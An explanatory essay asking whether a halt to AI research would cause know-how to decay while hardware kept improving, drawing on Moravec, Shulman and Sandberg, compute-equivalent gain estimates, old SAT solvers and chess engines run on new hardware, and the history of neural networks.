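# Would halting AI research leave society without the knowledge to build AI once the hardware is ready?

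## What is the argument that AI research must continue to keep the know-how alive?

The know-how argument is that research on artificial intelligence (AI) should continue, if only to preserve the knowledge of how to build it. Computers would keep improving even if AI research stopped, but the people who know how to build AI systems would move into other work and grow old, and their skills would be lost. When computers became powerful enough for AI far more capable than any that existed when the research stopped, nobody would know how to build it. The opposing view is that the ideas would survive, or that people could rediscover them, so a halt would delay AI without removing the ability to build it.

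### Hardware, know-how and halts

Building an AI system takes hardware and know-how. Hardware means chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity they use. It provides compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a system, which engineers count in arithmetic operations. An older unit, MIPS (millions of instructions per second), measures how fast a computer works. Know-how includes algorithms, the step-by-step methods by which a system learns from data and turns a question into an answer. A better algorithm gets the same performance from less compute, so know-how and hardware can partly substitute for each other.

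Some know-how is explicit, written down in papers, code, data sets and manuals. The rest is tacit, the skill and judgement that people acquire by doing the work and that documents do not fully capture. The roboticist Hans Moravec described a case in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson and others. Robotics groups had spent decades trying to build cheap special-purpose supercomputers, and by Moravec's account, each machine and its supporting software took about five years to become usable. In 1992 he spent a sabbatical at the company that made the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors linked in a grid. He tried half a dozen ways of fitting one robot program onto it, and learned from those attempts that he could get no more than about 40 MIPS, twice the speed of the computer on his desk.

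A halt is a stop to research aimed at more capable AI, and a pause is a halt meant to end on a set date or once some condition is met. Proposals differ in which activities they would stop. A ceiling on the compute anyone may use for training would stop large training runs but leave people free to think about algorithms and make chips. Other proposals would restrict the sharing of ideas. *Why a research ban that seems extreme*, a page on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book against building superhuman AI, defends a ban on publishing clever new algorithms, arguing that they are as dangerous as better hardware. A halt could also cover chip production.

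*Many Benefits of AGI Could Still Be Realized In A Pause* (2026) describes a narrower pause, which would stop work on AI that improves AI, research into the remaining obstacles to general human-level AI, and training that teaches long-range strategic skills useful for seizing power. Development of specialist systems in other fields could continue. A single company could also stop by itself, but *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that it would lose its best people to laboratories that carried on. The know-how would then survive at those laboratories. The know-how argument is strongest against a long, worldwide halt that ends both large training runs and the search for better algorithms while chipmakers carry on as before.

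### The hardware argument

Half of the reasoning comes from an older argument that reached the opposite conclusion. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, found versions of it in Moravec, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff and the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge. In this argument, hardware will keep improving until processing power beyond the human brain's is cheap, which should take a few decades. Somebody will then probably write the software for human-level AI within another two decades, so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

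In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match the brain. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take about 100 million MIPS. On the price trends of the time, a machine that powerful would cost around $1,000 in the 2020s.

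Moravec used the history of AI to argue that software would follow hardware. General computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the machines that AI researchers could afford stayed at about 1 MIPS, and the field "marked time". After 1990 the power available to AI programs doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. In the book chapter *Power and Presence* (1998), Moravec stated that the growth of computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive.

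Hanson thought the examples were a biased sample. Many researchers had avoided chess, image analysis and speech recognition because they expected slow computers to hold them back. They worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and Hanson saw no particular reason to expect progress on those to follow hardware speed. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, such as a few researchers receiving vast computing power overnight, but he maintained that computer power determined the pace of progress under the conditions of the time.

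The other two forecasters gave software a larger role than the label "hardware argument" suggests. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, guessed that hardware with the power of a brain cost about ten million dollars, and expected the price to halve every four years. But he called a general theory of problem solving the most critical bottleneck. He thought it could take anywhere from 1 to 50 years to develop, with 2 to 25 much more likely, and that human-level performance in several fields might take another decade or so after that. He also complained that too few people worked on the theory, because the commercial success of expert systems (programs that apply a specialist's rules) drew bright graduate students away. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, relied largely on hardware trends when he wrote that he would be surprised to see greater-than-human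 intelligence before 2005 or after 2030. But he expected many false starts in developing the software, so it would arrive only after hardware was well past the level of the brain.

### Fast computers and missing ideas

Critics objected to the step from hardware to software, because having a fast computer does not mean knowing how to make it intelligent. Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that when he was a student, his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that existing computers were already sufficient and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, humorously put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers also judged that the biggest bottleneck was finding the right algorithms, which nobody had come close to doing, and that hardware trends were therefore a poor guide to when human-level AI would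 arrive. He said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, but gave it a better than even chance before 2100.

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg asked what would follow if the critics were right, and presented their answer at a conference in Munich in October 2010. Sandberg summarised it in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). His version of the hardware argument allows thirty years for developing the software and ends in an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process of AI designing better AI, by 2070. He found continued hardware progress plausible, and an explosion after human-level AI moderately plausible, since people could copy a skilled AI and run it fast. The remaining step in the argument was the link between hardware and software.

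Much of Shulman and Sandberg's talk reviewed the evidence on this link, which they found real but weak in many domains. Better hardware had brought large gains in chess, text processing and computer vision, and had let researchers use bigger data sets and evolve new algorithms. It had also helped indirectly, because a growing computer industry drew more clever people into the subject. But software improvements often seemed to bring larger jumps. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence.

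From this they inferred that AI might be held back by serial bottlenecks, where each step has to wait for the one before. The necessary insights are rare, and researchers must design an experiment, run it and see the result before they can plan the next. Adding people does not help much. In Sandberg's example, 10,000 researchers working for one year would probably not beat 1,000 working on the same problem for ten. If serial bottlenecks are the constraint, progress should be slow, intermittent and perhaps unpredictable.

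The inference is weaker than it looks, because hardware could also have improved a billionfold with modest results if the problem simply needed more compute than anybody had yet spent on it. On Moravec's account, most of the rise before 1990 never reached AI researchers, whose machines stayed at 1 MIPS. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* argues that compute was historically the binding constraint and that ideas might have matured sooner if researchers had had more hardware to experiment on. Shulman and Sandberg were also judging the record as of 2010, before the large language models of the following decade. Still, their case for serial insight does not rest only on that record, since some experiments do have to wait for the results of others.

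They argue that if hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will run on about the largest machine its builders can afford. That would leave little computing power for more copies, and any intelligence explosion could at first go no faster than the supply of hardware grows. If ideas are the limit, there will be far more hardware than one AI needs by the time someone finds the last insight. The builders could use this surplus, called a hardware overhang, to run many copies at once, or faster and bigger versions, and the explosion may be sudden. An early singularity should therefore be relatively gradual and a late one sharp. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a late and smooth one. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) cites the talk for the same point, that AI created earlier would be likelier to take off slowly.

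Sandberg considered the sharp version dangerous because most societies would be unprepared and would have little time to make the AI docile. The remedies he mentioned included trying to remove the software limits early, which he presumed would be very hard, and deliberately slowing the improvement of chips, though he wondered who would want to. The first remedy, like the know-how argument, is a reason to do AI research now. But Sandberg worried that the missing ideas would turn up late and all at once, not that people would lose the ideas they already had.

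### The argument in five premises

Hanson touched on this question in his 1998 exchange with Moravec. Moravec had imagined a thousand researchers, each costing $100,000 a year and using a $100,000 workstation. He assumed that human-level AI needs a machine a million times as fast and that the cost of computing halves every year, so their workstations would become fast enough in year 20. If all but ten of the researchers were fired and the savings spent on supercomputers, the remaining ten would have adequate hardware in year 14. Moravec did not think ten people could manage it, because the work takes a great deal of trial and error, and a larger group has more chances to get lucky. Hanson replied that if large teams were no less efficient, the best plan would be to stop research at once and hire millions of researchers when the hardware became cheap enough. Anyone who argues that research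 must continue to preserve know-how has to explain why that plan would fail.

*Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* says that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, that such clusters are hard to build and maintain, and that a cluster crushed by regulation does not usually just move elsewhere. This gives some support to the idea that know-how is fragile, although the members of a cluster can keep their skills after it breaks up. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a pause would lower the quality of AI safety research because researchers could test their ideas only on existing or weaker models. That argument concerns knowledge of how to control AI, and it could be right even if knowledge of how to build AI would survive a pause.

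The full argument is put together from such pieces, and none of these writers should be assumed to endorse all of it. It concerns a halt to large training runs and the search for better algorithms, but not to chip production.

1. Hardware keeps improving during the halt.
2. Hardware alone does not yield AI; somebody has to know how to use it.
3. That know-how decays when research stops.
4. Once it has decayed, people cannot rebuild it quickly when they want it.
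5. To lack it at that point would be bad.

Therefore there is a reason not to halt AI research.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If a halt also stopped chip production, society would lack the hardware too, and might never reach the point where only the skills were missing. (If today's chips are already good enough, the argument doesn't require better ones, but somebody still has to keep making them.) If cheap hardware led to AI almost by itself, as the boldest reading of Moravec has it, losing some expertise would hardly matter. If know-how did not decay, engineers could resume where their predecessors left off. And if it decayed but could be recovered within a few years of renewed effort, the delay would be those few years. Sandberg's comparison of 10,000 researchers with 1,000 supports the argument here, since it suggests that more money and people cannot make up for lost time.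 But that comparison is about finding new insights, and recovering old ones may be much easier.

The last premise is easy to overlook because it sounds obvious. But someone who expects very capable AI to be dangerous may be glad if nobody can build it, and for that person the first four premises support a halt. The argument is also weaker because it needs all five premises. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is about a third.

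Chalmers predicts AI only "absent defeaters", where defeaters are whatever keeps intelligent beings from exercising their capacity to create intelligent systems. His examples include disasters, lack of inclination and active prevention. A halt is active prevention, and the dispute is over whether the capacity is still there once the halt ends. Chalmers admits that the line between a blocked capacity and an absent one is blurry.

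The counter-argument is that AI progress comes from hardware, which would keep improving during this kind of halt, and from ideas, which people can store or rediscover. A halt would therefore delay AI without removing the ability to build it. This counter-argument succeeds if either the third premise (that know-how decays) or the fourth (that rebuilding it is slow) is false. The researcher in *Conversation with an AI Researcher* gives a reason to doubt the fourth, which is that a line of AI work neglected for a few years quickly catches up, because faster hardware has made many of its problems easy. If so, a longer halt would give people more time to forget, but also better hardware to help them relearn.

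## How much of AI progress comes from hardware, and how much from ideas?

The second premise of the know-how argument is that hardware alone does not yield AI. A data centre without software does nothing, but people who restarted AI research after a halt would probably have at least an outdated way of training a system, and more compute can partly make up for outdated methods. The premise therefore matters only to the extent that compute is a poor substitute for the missing ideas. Researchers have measured in some detail how far extra compute can replace better methods in language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text.

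### Measuring an idea in compute

The usual measure of how much a new method helps is the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose an old method reaches a given level of performance with compute C. If the new method reaches the same level with compute C/f(C), then f(C) is the gain. A gain of 10 means that the new method needs a tenth of the compute, so anyone who knows only the old method can match it by using ten times as much. The gain depends on C because a method may help large systems more than small ones. It is undefined if the old method stops improving before it reaches the required level, because then no amount of compute can replace the missing idea.

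Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used the records of hundreds of language models to estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.83-fold a year. The compute used for training grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period. Because the two factors multiply, it is fair to compare them by their logarithms. On that scale, compute supplied about three fifths of the combined growth and better methods about two fifths.

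Hardware and ideas are hard to separate using historical records, because the models with the most compute also tend to use the newest methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a calculation by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this might lower the 22,000 figure by a factor of about ten. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments instead of relying on historical records.

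### A few large ideas

In an ablation experiment, Gundlach and colleagues replaced components of a small Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, with older ones. They changed parts such as the way it encodes word order and the procedure that adjusts its learned numbers, then measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the newer components gave less than a twofold gain. All the changes together, including the switch to the Transformer from the type of network that preceded it, gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding other papers' estimates for improvements they had not tested brought the total to about 76-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

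Most of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues trained systems at many sizes. They compared Transformers with an older type of network, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a text one word at a time and carries a running memory forward. The Transformer's lead grew with compute. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The researchers then extended the trend to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for the compute used to train a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they estimated that moving from LSTMs to early Transformers cut the compute needed 352-fold.

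A second gain came from a better way of dividing a computing budget between model size and the amount of training text. In 2020, an influential study advised developers to put most of any extra compute into bigger models. Two years later, the study that introduced a model called Chinchilla found that size and data should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this rebalancing gave a 3.7-fold gain for a 2023 computing budget. The remaining improvements in their reconstruction give a combined gain of 2.6-fold, which brings the total, including the Transformer, to about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer accounts for 72 per cent of that total, and the Transformer and the rebalancing together account for 88 per cent.

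These figures rest on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million learned numbers, and the 2023 compute budget is roughly 100,000 times what it takes to train such a model. The result depends heavily on how much faster Transformers improve with compute than LSTMs do. When the researchers made that difference 25 per cent larger or smaller, keeping the curves fixed at a size they had tested, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. LSTMs might also do better with more tuning, since developers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have made no comparable effort for LSTMs. The two large ideas dominated in every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried, so that finding is more secure than the totals.

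Some know-how, such as which settings to use in training, hardly shows up in such a list of ideas. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer when they used an older training procedure on more than 128 examples at a time. Another group had made that procedure work almost as well as its modern replacement by choosing the right settings.

Data matter too, but Gundlach and colleagues did not experiment with them. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of model designs and public data sets from different years between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ training operations, the newer data gave a 12-fold gain and the newer designs a 3.7-fold gain. The comparison starts after the Transformer's arrival, so it leaves out the largest gain in design. The 2019 data came from web pages that Reddit users had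 linked to and voted up. By 2025, developers used scrapes of the whole web and trained separate programs to select the text most useful for training a model.

Patel and Han think that careful selection of data may matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare. They also argue that better designs helped mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable, rather than by improving efficiency. As models and clusters of chips grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow, and much research has gone into preventing this. If they are right, compute-equivalent gains understate how much hardware depends on know-how, because someone with a vast new data centre and methods suited to a small one might be unable to use most of it.

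### How far behind would a frozen field be?

If research had stopped with LSTMs while hardware kept improving, developers would need 352 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained on a 2023 budget. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a 352-fold increase would take log 352 / log 4.1, or about 4.2 years. That is a short delay for losing the most valuable idea in the field, so hardware looks like a good substitute for ideas.

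But training compute grew that fast mainly because developers spent more. Price-performance, the amount of compute a dollar buys, rises much more slowly. If it follows Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chips double in power about every two years, it grows about 1.4-fold a year. The remaining 2.9-fold a year then came from larger budgets and longer training runs. On a constant budget, the frozen field would have to wait about 17 years for the 8.5 doublings it needs.

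The same calculation works for someone who lacks every improvement made between 2012 and 2023:

| What the frozen field lacks | Compute-equivalent gain | Wait if compute grows 4.1-fold a year | Wait if compute grows 32-fold a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Transformer alone | 352 | 4.2 years | 17 years |
| All improvements, lowest estimate in the range above | 485 | 4.4 years | 18 years |
| All improvements, central estimate of Gundlach and colleagues | 3,360 | 5.8 years | 23 years |
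| All improvements, estimate of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 22,000 | 7.1 years | 29 years |
| All improvements, highest estimate in the range above | 35,860 | 7.4 years | 30 years |

The wait depends on the logarithm of the gain, so even large errors in estimating the gain change the wait only moderately. The growth rate of compute matters much more. The wait would fall from 17 years to 8.5 if the cost of computing halved every year, as in Moravec, and rise to 34 if it halved every four years, as in Solomonoff.

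For a halt that stops large training runs but not chip production, price-performance is the better guide, because training budgets would stop growing while demand from other industries kept making chips cheaper. But the budgets could come back when the halt ended. After ten years at the pace of Moore's law, a developer would need only 11 times the old budget to buy 352 times the compute, and a wealthy company or a government might pay that immediately.

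The calculation also assumes that the frozen field has lost nothing else, still has people who can train LSTMs, and needs only to match the models of 2023. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale, by about 63 per cent for each year of compute growth at the historical rate, so lacking it would be a greater handicap if the target were a later, more capable model.

### Ideas that need hardware

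Some ideas help little without a great deal of hardware, so hardware and know-how are not as separate as the premise assumes. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network processes each word. It might give a 1.1-fold gain in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and a fourfold gain at 10²⁵. A researcher with a small computer would see only a slight improvement and might well discard the idea. Gundlach and colleagues add that some valuable methods could even make small systems worse.

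Some of what looks like progress from new ideas may therefore come from old ideas that become more valuable as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers with the same design and more compute each year. Their efficiency appears to rise by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays constant at twofold. This counts against the know-how argument. If people kept the idea of the Transformer through a halt while hardware improved, it would be more valuable at the end than at the beginning, even if nobody had added to it.

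Davidson thinks the effect on recent measurements is small, because AI companies probably compare each new model with methods only a year or so old. In his example, a company trains a model in 2026 with three times the compute it used in 2025, and finds that its methods have become about three times as efficient. If it had tested the new methods at the 2025 scale, it would have found them 2.5 times as efficient. The distortion builds up over a decade of rising budgets, the case Gundlach and colleagues studied.

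Researchers also need hardware to find ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45. By this formula, a laboratory that kept all its researchers but lost nine tenths of its experimental compute would progress at about 35 per cent of its former rate. In the formula, extra researchers can make up for missing compute. In reality they may not be able to, which is why Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list experimental compute among the possible bottlenecks.

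*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Peter Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop each of 36 innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For innovations that took substantial resources, the compute required doubled every year. Yet about half of the 36 could have been developed under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, or under a limit of eight modern AI chips. Barnett concluded that caps on compute alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

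Half of the innovations need not account for half of the progress, since the Transformer contributed more than everything else in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction. But discovering the Transformer took little hardware. Its inventors trained the largest version in their 2017 paper for three and a half days on eight chips. They could not have seen its full value at that size, but they saw enough value to publish it.

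The bias toward large-scale methods may also result from growing budgets. When compute is growing fast, laboratories have good reason to look for methods that work well in large systems, and little reason to look for ones that help only small systems. With a fixed amount of compute, they might have found different ideas and still made good progress.

A public contest gives some support to this reading. Since May 2024, volunteers have competed to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance on standard hardware as quickly as possible. In 82 steps they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that each one per cent of improvement took about 16 hours of human work. Two of the most active contributors said they had spent most of their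 time on ideas that failed. Cunningham and colleagues similarly estimate that the compute needed to match GPT-2's predictions fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

Both figures are hard to reconcile with the finding that small systems gained less than 100-fold from better methods. The contest measures time, so it also rewards programming tricks that make the same calculation run faster, and a method tuned to one target may not help much elsewhere. Gundlach and colleagues tested standard components and relied on other papers for their data figures. Even so, a halt that banned only large training runs would probably leave room for a good deal of discovery, though also banning small experiments would leave much less.

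### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Richard Sutton made the best-known case for hardware in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that, over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use more computation had won by a large margin. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had built their own understanding of the subject into their programs. This helped for a while, but programs that relied on search or learning overtook these programs as computers became faster.

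The evidence from language models fits parts of Sutton's essay and parts of the views it seems to contradict, which are McCarthy's view that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs and Chalmers's that its main bottleneck was finding the right algorithms. One new idea, the Transformer, supplied most of the measured gain in efficiency, as McCarthy might have hoped. But the Transformer contains no theory of grammar or meaning. It is a general learning method that uses compute better than its predecessor did, which is the kind of idea Sutton expected to win. Sutton's history also does not show that hardware works without ideas, because people had to discover search and learning.

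For the know-how argument, the two views differ mainly in how much knowledge a society would need to preserve. If Sutton is right, it could forget most of what specialists know about particular problems and still build capable AI, provided it kept a few general methods and enough skill to run them on large machines. It would need to preserve far more if progress depends on a long list of special insights. The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that the list is short, at least for training efficiency.

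### The record since 2023

Gundlach and colleagues considered only innovations up to 2023, and training has changed since. The first stage, pretraining, teaches a model to predict text. Developers track progress in this stage by the model's loss, which falls as its predictions improve. Later stages teach the model to answer questions, write code or reason through a problem before answering. They rely partly on reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and gets a reward for doing well.

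OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) reported the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on its own computer code. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only to a lesser extent to AI systems that do research. Because OpenAI does not separate the effect of research from that of compute, we can't tell from the acceleration which mattered more.

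The curve itself is also open to doubt. It covers only 13 models, few of them from 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is a product of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it's possible, since there is little test data.

The slow stretch before 2026 may be more informative. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports his comparison of OpenAI's models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index that combines many tests of ability. GPT-4.5, a larger model, had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. Reinforcement learning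 raised scores more than a larger model did, though at this scale it also takes a lot of compute.

Compute-equivalent gains can capture some of this. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although such models cost much more to run. A field that lacked only this idea would need six to seven years of Moore's law to compensate. Another approach compares models by what they can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of ability using their scores on 38 tests, and estimated that methods had improved somewhat faster than earlier studies had found.

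Sam McCandlish, co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, also said in December 2026 that many of the latest improvements came from better algorithms and not just from more compute, though compute was still an important foundation for the research. He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were among the most capable in the world (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). A society that kept its chips but lost those algorithms would lose much of the recent progress until it rediscovered them or had enough compute to do without them.

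## What happened when AI ideas and hardware arrived at different times?

Nobody has ever halted AI research and restarted it decades later, so we have no direct evidence of how a halted field would do on better computers. Two other kinds of evidence can partly substitute. First, programmers have run old software on new machines and new software on old ones. Second, neural networks, the kind of system behind today's language models, spent decades out of favour, although researchers had published most of the main ideas long before they had computers fast enough to benefit from them.

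### Old solvers on new computers

A SAT solver takes a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, and either finds values that make the formula true or shows that none exist. Engineers translate practical problems, such as checking a chip design, into such formulas. Trying every combination is impractical for large formulas, because each extra variable doubles the number of combinations, so a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only ten more variables. The standard method of the early 1990s fixed one variable at a time, worked out what followed, and backed up when it hit a contradiction. Solvers of the late 1990s also turned each contradiction into a new rule that kept the search out of similar dead ends, a method called conflict-driven clause learning.

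Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on two computers. One had a 467 MHz Pentium III processor from 1999, the other a Xeon processor bought in 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. On average they solved this many:

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
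|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

Solvers using new ideas on the old computer did slightly better than solvers using old ideas on the new one. But when Fichte and colleagues counted a problem for a side if any of its three solvers could solve it, the sides tied at 124 problems.

A field that stopped in 2003 and bought new computers in 2019 would have gone from solving 53 problems to solving 80, while the real field reached 191. Better hardware alone raised the total by 27 and better methods alone raised it by 41, but together they raised it by 138. The newer methods helped more on the faster machine, much as the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with compute. Tuning explains some of this. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition, solved 195 problems on the new computer and only 77 on the old one, and Fichte and colleagues suspect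 that its developers tuned it closely to modern hardware.

The averages also hide how much depends on which ideas a field has when it stops. Siege, from 2003, solved 37 problems on the old computer and 93 on the new one. Grasp, from 1996, went from 73 to 76. Satz, a 1998 solver that used the older method, went only from 7 to 9 with twenty years of hardware progress. But with a program to simplify the formulas first, the computer scientist Donald Knuth's version of the older method went from 4 to 45, more than his version of the newer method solved on the old computer.

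Fichte and colleagues had trouble even finding the old solvers. The source code of siege seems to have disappeared after its author retired. BerkMin turned up in a backup but would not run on a modern system. Colleagues had to search old disks and mailboxes for other solvers. The field lost these programs within twenty years, but it kept the methods because people went on using them in newer solvers.

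### Old chess programs on new computers

IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), hippke, a user of the forum LessWrong, tested how slow a computer could be and still play as well as Kasparov with modern software. Hippke limited how many positions the program Stockfish 8 could examine, and rated it through thousands of games against slower copies of itself and older programs. Stockfish reached Kasparov's level at 68 million instructions per second (MIPS). A 486 processor, available for desktop computers in 1994, ran at about 70 MIPS.

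An ordinary computer could therefore have beaten the chess champion three years before Deep Blue, if anybody had known how to program it. hippke put this hardware overhang at slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute. These figures are estimates because Stockfish did not run on a real 486 and may have had more memory than a 486 would have had.

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for two matches between an old chess program and a new one. In the first, the old program runs on a computer of its own time, to find how many times less compute the new program needs to beat it. In the second, the new program runs on a modern computer, to find how many times more compute the old program needs to catch up. If the second factor is much larger, a good part of the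 progress came from adapting programs to bigger computers and would have been little use on small ones.

hippke reported some results in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Going the other way, Stockfish 13 could match Stockfish 3 with a thirtieth of the compute, though that figure rests on only ten games. Because the factors are so close, adaptation seems to have mattered little over those eight years. Comparable processors became about eight times as fast in the same period, enough to close 30 to 50 per cent of the gap between the two programs' ratings.

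The old software did worse over a longer time gap. Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 on a modern server, drew 18 and won none. Rebel had about 200 times as much compute on the server as on a 1994 Pentium, which raised its rating by 274 points. On the Pentium it had been 1,215 points behind Stockfish on the server, so 25 years of hardware progress closed 23 per cent of the rating gap. By hippke's estimate, doubling a chess program's speed adds about 300 points on a very slow machine but only 30 after ten doublings.

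### Why chess and SAT may mislead

People have measured chess programs and SAT solvers in much the same way for decades, so they are convenient to study but may not be typical. One commenter on Christiano's post argued that a long record of steady progress is a sign that a problem yields to many small tricks. In other fields, a single paper can make an impossible task easy. Christiano thought the returns to research on one kind of software were still some evidence about the returns on other kinds.

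Learning from data is a more serious difference. A conventional chess program uses faster hardware to search a little deeper, while a neural network can use it to learn during training, which happens before the first game and takes most of the computation. Another commenter gave the example of KataGo, a program for the board game Go. Once trained, it plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core with almost no search. Older programs could not reach that level even on large clusters. The commenter credited this mainly to hardware that made training practical, since the algorithms drew on comparatively old literature. If that is right, chess and SAT understate how much a frozen field could gain from faster computers, provided the field already had a good learning method.

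These experiments also don't account for forgetting. The old programs ran because someone had kept a copy and someone else knew how to make it work. The results measure how useful the missing ideas would be, but they provide little evidence about whether people would still have the old ones. The history of neural networks provides better evidence on that because it includes both neglect and rediscovery.

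### How cold were the AI winters?

Popular histories describe two "AI winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed. The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a column in Communications of the ACM, that the first, in the 1970s, never happened. Membership of the main American society for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, according to his lecture slides. The podcast network TWiT summarises his finding as a funding "frost" at a few elite laboratories while the field as a whole grew. In another column for the magazine, Haigh dates the real winter from the collapse of a government-funded boom in expert systems in the 1980s and describes it as a two-decade slump.

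Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks*, rejects the usual story that researchers abandoned neural networks until the 1980s after a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert exposed the limits of simple networks. In Soviet Ukraine, Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa were training networks with many layers in 1965, one layer at a time, and had reached eight layers by 1971. In 1967, Shun-ichi Amari in Japan proposed training all the layers together. Jürgen Schmidhuber is a participant in this history with long-standing disputes over credit, so his dates are more reliable than his judgments about who deserves it. But the dates do show that work went on in places where English-speaking researchers seldom looked.

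### Backpropagation, found at least three times

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. To learn, it needs to know how a small change in each weight would affect its error. Backpropagation works this out by starting from the error and going back through the layers with the chain rule of calculus. If a weight w affects a hidden unit h, which affects the output y, then the effect of w on the error E is

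dE/dw = dE/dy × dy/dh × dh/dw.

One backward pass gives this figure for every weight, and the computer then adjusts them all slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

Control engineers used close relatives of backpropagation in the early 1960s. Seppo Linnainmaa set out the general algorithm in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis on how rounding errors build up in long calculations. *Backstory of backpropagation*, a history based largely on interviews with the researchers, finds that hardly anybody cited the thesis before the 2010s.

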